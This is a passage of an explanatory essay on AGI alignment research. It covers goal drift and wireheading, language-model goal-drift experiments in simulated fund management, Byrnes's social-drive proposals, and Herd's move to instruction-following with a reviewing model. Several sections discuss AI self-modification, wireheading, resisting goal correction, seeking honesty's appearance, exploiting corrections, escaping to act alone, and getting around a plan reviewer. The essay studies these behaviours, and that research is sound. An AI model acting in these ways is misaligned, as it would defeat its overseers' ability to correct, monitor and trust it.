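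Jilk finds this conclusion somewhat reassuring, since an AI that can reconsider its purposes is less likely to pursue a crude goal to a catastrophic end. But an AGI that can overrule a desire for power can also overrule its concern for people. Humans still feel some pull from a drive they act against, as a hunger striker still feels hungry, but software that can edit itself might remove the drive altogether. On balance, this weakens the case for relying on built-in drives, though they may still be worth including to influence what the AGI later decides.

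### Four ways for goals to change

Herd and colleagues examined the problem more closely in the 2018 chapter, which distinguishes four ways in which an agent's effective goals can change.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Ordinary learning changes what the agent values | A person learns to like mushrooms |
| Representation drift | Ordinary learning changes how the agent understands the things its goals refer to | A person decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection |
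| Motivation hacking | The agent deliberately alters its own motivation system | A person has a device implanted that produces constant ecstasy |
| Representation hacking | The agent deliberately alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | An agent that values fluffy bunnies simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

The authors use "wireheading" for both kinds of hacking. The word comes from a 1969 science-fiction story by Larry Niven about people who stimulate their brains' pleasure centres with electricity. Taking euphoric drugs is the closest thing in ordinary life.

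The dopamine-based learning described earlier naturally produces motivation drift. This drift explains why people collect stamps even when their neighbours are hungry. The obvious remedy is to fix the agent's goals in advance and let nothing else acquire value. The agent would then judge every action by predicting how far it would serve those goals.

But a fixed goal still refers to something, and the agent's understanding of that thing will change as it learns. Even "make diamonds" is not entirely safe. Builders might define a diamond by the arrangement of its carbon atoms, and the agent might later adopt a deeper theory of physics in which atoms are not fundamental. "Make people happy" is much less safe. An agent might begin with ordinary kindness and later conclude that forcing heroin on everyone fits the goal better.

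Humans have some protection against this because their motivations drift. The chapter borrows the example of a Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word and then loses their faith. Many such people keep helping, and the authors suggest that by then they value helping for its own sake. An agent with a single fixed goal values helping only as a means to that goal, so if its understanding of the goal changes, it can suddenly lose its reason to help. Fixing the goal therefore prevents motivation drift but makes representation drift more dangerous.

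The human-like remedy is therefore to let value spread to many things, so that no single change in the system's understanding can overturn all its values. It is uncertain how far value would spread in a real system. The chapter assumes that it can reach ideas as abstract as "truth", which is much further than the one or two steps that the PVLV model of dopamine allows.

If value does spread that widely, it can also spread to the wrong things. A simulated bunny resembles a real one in most of the ways the agent has learned to value. An agent that has often enjoyed new pleasures may also come to value the idea of new pleasures, which would make a device that supplies them without limit attractive.

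### The pleasure device

In the paper's thought experiment, someone offers you an implant that makes every moment ecstatic. It switches off long enough for you to look after your physical needs and has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. An AI that could edit its own reward system would have roughly this option.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has ten years ahead of it, and its present goal is to help people. If it refuses the device, it helps 10 people a year and receives 1 unit of reward for each. If it accepts, it spends the first year on the installation and receives no reward, then receives 50 units a year for nine years and helps nobody.

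| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | 100 | 0 |
| Total future reward | 100 | 450 |
| Score by the present goal, at 1 point per person | 100 | 0 |

An agent that maximises total future reward accepts the device, because 450 is more than 100, while an agent that judges by its present goal refuses it, because 100 is more than 0. Both can predict that the device would feel wonderful, but the second doesn't count this in the device's favour.

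Humans are somewhere in between, since pleasure is one of the things we already want. Suppose each unit of reward is also worth $w$ points under the agent's present goals. Refusing is then worth $100 + 100w$ and accepting $450w$, so the agent accepts if $w$ is more than about 0.29. If the device is ten times as strong, the threshold falls to about 0.023. An AI that could raise its own reward without limit would be safe from this temptation only if it had almost no interest in reward for its own sake, or if it stopped wanting more beyond some amount.

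*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of this contrast. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have then, so its best plan is to adopt a goal that gives every situation a perfect score. A "realistic" agent predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present goals. The paper proves that an optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. For example, it would not rewrite its goal of winning at chess, because its future self would then play worse.

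The proof doesn't cover everything that Herd and colleagues include in wireheading. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The refusal to change is also a serious problem if the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal for the same reason that it refuses the device.

Herd and colleagues think the realistic solution is sound in the abstract but are not entirely convinced it would work in practice. Predicting the full consequences of every action takes far more computation than relying on learned values, and humans seem to do it for only some decisions. As a compromise, they suggest an AGI might use quick learned values to direct its thoughts and reserve full prediction for its actions, especially changes to itself. They take the danger seriously because a wireheading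 superintelligence would want to protect its supply of reward, and eliminating humans might be the surest way to do that.

The chapter ends with a dilemma. A human-like motivation system reduces representation drift but makes motivation drift and both kinds of hacking more likely, while fixed goals have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The authors still lean towards the human-like design, partly because they think it would be easier to build. But the chapter makes the 2017 proposal look riskier, since any of the four changes could affect a social drive. For example, an AGI built to enjoy human company might come to prefer simulated friends.

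### Goal change in language models

In September 2025, Herd returned to the subject in a long post about large language models (LLMs), *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. The post describes a future version of Anthropic's Claude that is helpful, ethical and good at long tasks. It would constantly reason about what each subtask was for, because this helps it do the work well. Eventually it might reason about why it follows the user's instructions at all. Its training would not have given it a clear answer, since its goals exist only as tendencies spread across the network.

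The AI could reach a harmless answer, or it could decide that keeping people from harm means controlling them. If it had lasting memory, it could keep acting on that conclusion. This resembles representation drift, except that the change comes from deliberate reasoning. It makes Jilk's 2017 conclusion look much less comforting, because an AI that questions its values may settle on worse ones. Herd adds that brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward help keep people's values stable when they reflect, and that language models lack those mechanisms. Herd calls the prospects for keeping such an AI aligned "a definite maybe". Developers could train a model not to reason about its deepest goals, or monitor its reasoning, but Herd expects such measures to delay the problem rather than prevent it.

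Herd found no experiment that directly tested this worry, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler kind of change in *Technical Report*. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then put pressure on the model to pursue the opposite goal, but never ordered it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to investments that served the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2.

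With a plainly worded goal, the four models' average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift. Further tests suggested that the models were partly copying their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations in those tests were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, ten runs per test and more explicit instructions. Over 30 rounds of trading, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in the trading tests. Most of the models recovered well when sorting patients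 in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

These systems are not copies of the brain, their goals came from a few sentences of instructions, and their networks did not change during the test, so the results can't show how a brain-like AGI's drives would hold up over years of learning. But they give a small example of Jilk's gap between intentions and actions. In some of the trading tests, models correctly identified the goal they were supposed to pursue and put new money into the right stocks, but never sold the wrong ones they already held.

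## Later work on brain-like AGI, and Herd's change of mind

The most detailed later work on the problem is by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He began the online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* in 2022 and substantially revised it in January 2026. He considers brain-like AGI a danger to prepare for and asks people not to start new projects to build it.

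In Byrnes's model, more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume is a "learning subsystem" that starts out with no useful knowledge. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life it produces more or less random outputs, such as twitches, and it improves through experience. The genes specify the "steering subsystem", which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs reflexes and sends the reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue. A squirrel and a human may have roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts, while the human's rewards things like social status.

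This is close to Leabra, in which the hypothalamus signals food and other regions learn what predicts it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists O'Reilly as a probable supporter because O'Reilly said in an interview that the cortex learns from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would disagree, since they think the cortex has specialised modules from birth. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's view that AI alignment researchers should look to the steering subsystem for insights.

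The steering subsystem has no direct access to what the learning subsystem has learned. Genes cannot contain the instruction "feel bad when a friend is disappointed", because the neurons that will represent friends or disappointment are not fixed in advance. For simple cases, animals have evolved crude built-in sensors. A mouse's brainstem, for example, detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes the mouse run. Social drives are much harder to explain, because another person's disappointment has no fixed shape or sound.

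### Intelligence without kindness

The 2017 paper suggested that social drives may be essential for a brain-like system to become intelligent. In the third part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes finds this very hard to believe. High-functioning sociopaths understand language, science and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans, yet they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. People with autism or schizophrenia also have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ from the typical ones in other ways. Byrnes even doubts that social instincts help a system become intelligent.

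This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require kindness, but weaker evidence against the 2017 claim, which was about drives that promote social interaction. Byrnes notes that sociopaths find it more interesting to manipulate people than toys, so they do have some interest in people. Byrnes also thinks an AGI may need an innate tendency to pay attention to people and language, because curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever. So Byrnes and Jilk et al. may agree that a young AGI needs some social interest, though Byrnes thinks it might need this only early in training.

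If Byrnes is right, builders can copy the learning subsystem, add curiosity, and reward whatever they like, such as a rising bank balance. No animal has an innate drive to pursue that. This would work well until the system became clever enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman" motives by default.

The Astera Institute is an example of how this could happen. According to Astera's *AGI Program*, its Obelisk team takes a neuroscience-informed approach to building AGI. The problems the team says it is working on are all about capability: how an agent adapts to a changing environment, how it works out which actions earned a delayed reward, and how higher-level planning arises. Astera also says it takes the risks seriously and will consider safety before it releases code or results. Byrnes, one of a few safety-focused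 staff there, reports that some colleagues trying to build brain-like AGI have a different view of extinction risk.

### Two routes to a safe system

Byrnes describes two possible routes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. To build a "controlled AGI", designers choose a specific goal, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and try to make the system pursue exactly that. To build a "social-instinct AGI", they work out which innate drives lead humans to behave well, edit them, and install them in the AGI. They would not know the AGI's eventual goals in advance, but their confidence would come from understanding the process that produced them.

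Byrnes recommends research on both, partly because designers could combine them. He is more optimistic about social instincts because humans show that such instincts can lead to kindness, whereas nobody has seen a controlled AGI.

The social-instinct route closely resembles the 2017 proposal, though there are several differences. Byrnes discusses the paper, calling it "generally quite reasonable" and largely consistent with his series. His comments are evidence that he agrees with the paper, but not that he got the idea from it.

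| Question | Jilk and colleagues, 2017 | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Does intelligence need social drives? | Perhaps | Probably not, apart from some built-in attention to people |
| What are the drives for? | Developing cognitive abilities and favouring outcomes that are good for people | Mainly producing good motives |
| Where would the design come from? | Existing psychology, as a source of initial ideas | A detailed account of the brain circuits, which does not yet exist |
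| How far can builders rely on human behaviour as a guide? | It is appropriate and crucial | It is useful, but the AGI will differ from every human in some respects |
| How should the AGI grow up? | Much like a child, among people | Perhaps mostly by watching people |

The disagreement about human behaviour matters most for safety. If an AGI were within the normal human range in every respect, its designers could look at how people behave. But it probably won't have a human body or childhood, it may have ten times as many simulated neurons, and its designers will have copied the social circuits imperfectly. Byrnes concludes that designers need a theory of how each drive combines with experience to produce adult values, so that they can predict what a changed version would do. Nobody has written this theory, which would fill a textbook.

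Byrnes agrees with Jilk and his colleagues that a loving upbringing is not enough by itself. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in caring homes, sometimes with gruesome results, because the animals lacked the innate drives that make a child respond to such care. The 2017 proposal avoids this mistake by installing the drives first. Byrnes thinks the proposed upbringing would probably work, but doubts that it is practical. If brain-like software ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Adding 5,000 hours of live conversation would take another 30 weeks, and a less careful competitor could skip the conversation. To shorten the delay, several copies of the AGI could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned. Byrnes would also consider replacing most of the conversation with videos, which the AGI could watch at high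 speed.

Byrnes also expects the effects of upbringing to fade as the AGI keeps learning in the outside world, much as grown children drop habits their parents enforced. The exception is anything the young AGI makes permanent, for instance by editing its own code.

### Sympathy and approval

In July 2026 Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which specifies the drives much more fully than the 2017 paper did. It assumes that a research group has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that is indifferent to human welfare, that others will follow within a year or two, and that the programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write.

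Byrnes's answer starts from two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the other person's feelings are about oneself. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes explains that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased while she is paying attention to me, I feel good, so I come to want Zoe to like me and what I do.

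Byrnes expects sympathy to produce a desire for people to feel pleasure. That desire alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AGI might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, the same outcome that Herd and colleagues feared from an agent told to make people happy. The desire for approval is supposed to prevent this. People who want approval also imagine how others would see them, and over time this becomes pride in, for example, being honest or respecting what others want. An AGI that took pride in respecting people's choices would have a reason not to drug them.

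Byrnes would not copy all human instincts, partly because they might produce different behaviour outside a human body and culture. Some are also plainly undesirable. Byrnes's account includes versions of both drives for enemies, which make it pleasant to see enemies suffer and to provoke them. An AGI could probably do without these, but removing them might have side effects. If we understand other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, an AGI that could not feel spite might fail to understand spiteful people.

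Installing the drives would be difficult, because a reward function cannot respond to Zoe's pleasure unless something in the system identifies it. Byrnes's tentative plan is to let the AGI watch many videos of people until it forms its own concepts of human feelings, then find and label those concepts inside its network. Sympathy could develop from videos alone, but approval would also require live people who react to the AGI. The underlying theory is also uncertain. Byrnes calls the brain circuit "putative" and worked it out largely from general principles and everyday behaviour.

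### Three ways it could go wrong

The AGI might care about the wrong things. Humans seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which reliably trigger concern for family members and not for bacteria. People disagree about cases in between, such as flies and bees. An AGI whose detectors were too narrow could be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria, and one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It helps that engineers can already build good detectors for faces and speech. But people also stop empathising with someone when empathy becomes unpleasant, and a better face detector would not prevent an AGI from doing the same.

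The good behaviour might also depend on a balance of power. Byrnes presents this problem as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he thinks of the shame of being caught, but a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever catch. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

The optimist replies that pride doesn't need a real audience. Some people try to act in a way that Jesus or a cartoon hero would approve of, and they can't brainwash a cartoon hero into approving of them. Byrnes also readily disagrees with people in public, even when it will annoy them, and worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. This suggests that his motive is pride in being honest and correct, not fear of disapproval. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in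 Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". The pessimist suspects that pride still needs occasional real approval and disapproval to keep it steady, since people often go wrong in isolation or with unchecked power.

Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up the right way. One person's introspection and one contested example of a ruler are weak evidence about an agent that no one could resist, especially since Lee still had colleagues, rivals and voters.

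Finally, the AGI's desire for a certain outcome might gradually override its virtues. Suppose it wants everyone to be in constant bliss but also wants to respect social norms. It could slowly shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted, without ever breaking one. The optimist answers that an AGI with real virtues would notice this and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single powerful AGI could plan ahead to protect its values. The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect.

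That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the right strength may depend on how powerful the AGI is. In an example with invented numbers, the AGI violates a norm if $s \times p$ is more than $c$, where $s$ is the strength of its sympathy, $p$ is the pleasure the violation would bring people, and $c$ is the pride it would lose, set here at 100.

| Situation | Pleasure available ($p$) | The AGI respects the norm if $s$ is at most |
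|---|---|---|
| An everyday favour | 10 | 10 |
| A redesign of society | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

If designers set $s$ at 1, the AGI behaves well in everyday life but then redesigns society against people's wishes. If they set it at 0.0001, sympathy hardly affects everyday behaviour. A middle setting could still work if the AGI lost much more pride over large wrongs than small ones, or if extra pleasure counted for less and less. Byrnes accepts that nobody knows the right setting, but regards this as a practical difficulty rather than proof that the approach must fail.

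Safe motives may also not need to resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's virtues or rules can rest on alien concepts, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. The essay concedes that an AI might still find a harmful route to its goals that its rules happen to allow.

### An honest adviser

Byrnes's favourite plan in the *Notes* is to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tell people the truth about them. It could read every book and website but not alter them. It would discuss the options with humans, who would decide what to do.

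The hard part is making the AGI's honesty sincere. If designers reward the AGI with the approval of someone who values honesty, it will probably learn to *seem* honest, which is easier to learn and earns the same approval. Byrnes would instead start by giving the AGI an innate dislike of being confused. Someone who innately loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and then to take pride in becoming one. Similarly, an AGI that loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain them clearly, and to take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way, and admits that this may be part of why the plan appeals to him.

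Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse. People might ignore the AGI's advice, or it might care so much about the future that it escapes and acts alone. Training the AGI also poses a dilemma. If designers keep correcting its sense of what is honest or good, it may eventually learn to exploit flaws in the corrections. If they stop, its concepts will change as it learns, and the old corrections will no longer work as intended. Herd and colleagues found a similar dilemma in 2018, in which protecting an agent's goals from one kind of change exposed them to another.

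### Herd's reassessment

In a 2025 comment on LessWrong, Herd wrote that the 2017 paper's framing is no longer "adequate to align AGI even if it's fairly human-like". The first reason Herd gave is that an AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are "tricky to reverse-engineer", as Byrnes's long and rather solitary effort shows. The second is that even with those instincts, humans behave well only within a particular social context, which an AGI would not share.

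More neuroscience could resolve the objection about reverse-engineering, but not, by itself, the one about social context, since an AGI with a perfect copy of human instincts would still lack human circumstances. The latter objection is much the same as Byrnes's worry about the balance of power, though Byrnes thinks the right design might overcome the problem.

Herd still saw some value in anthropomorphic reasoning. In a May 2025 post, *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd suggested that comparing AI to humans can help people see its dangers, because humans understand their situation, pursue goals persistently, deceive each other, and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities. Herd tentatively thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but warned against assuming that an AGI will be mostly harmless because most people are. Herd seems right to treat the comparison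 as a warning but not as reassurance. Goals and intelligence are enough to make a system dangerous, and any AGI will have both, but human decency also depends on other traits that an AGI may lack.

Herd's research overview of June 2026, *My research agenda and work*, excludes the paper from Herd's own alignment publications. Herd explains that it was more a collaboration than Herd's own work and does not accurately reflect Herd's current beliefs. The other authors do not necessarily share Herd's change of mind. In the later essay on raising an AGI like a child, Jilk wants a system that is "neuromorphic throughout", including in its higher-level thinking.

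### Herd's present approach

Herd now sees a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first AI able to take control from humans will be a language model with added abilities that today's models lack, namely lasting memory, planning, and awareness of its own errors and uncertainty. Herd calls such a system "loosely brainlike", and compares today's models to a person who has good language areas but no memory of past episodes and little self-control. Herd still draws on decades of work on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, but to predict what developers will add rather than to recommend social drives. Herd's early forecasts were partly wrong. In 2023 Herd expected simple programs that gave language models memory and plans to become useful quickly, and they did not.

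For such systems, Herd has mostly worked on instruction-following. Developers would make carrying out instructions the AI's central goal, rather than try to give it a complete and correct set of values. People could then tell it to be honest about its flaws and to help correct them while it was still under their control. Herd would also have a separate copy of the model review each plan before the agent acts on it. This resembles the filter Jilk proposed in 2016, except that the reviewer is a language model, so nobody could verify it the way they could verify a small program. Herd accepts that a highly intelligent model could probably get around this review.

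This approach replaces the 2017 hope that an AGI would be good to people because it cared about them. Its great weakness is that whoever gives the instructions controls the AI's power. Herd came to think that several people with obedient superintelligences might be almost as dangerous as a misaligned superintelligence, and this "substantially" shifted Herd's hopes back towards AI with good values of its own. Herd still weakly believes that instruction-following is the easier target. In August 2026 Herd was still writing about the risks of making powerful AI obey one person or a small group.

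Byrnes thinks the methods that make language models fairly obedient will not carry over to brain-like AGI. On this account, language models get most of their abilities, and their acceptable behaviour, from imitating human writing. A brain-like AGI would instead learn mostly from reward, so its behaviour would depend on what its designers chose to reward. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in perhaps 5 to 25 years, with little confidence in either figure. Herd finds it plausible that such a system could overtake language models, which would bring back the problem of designing its drives.
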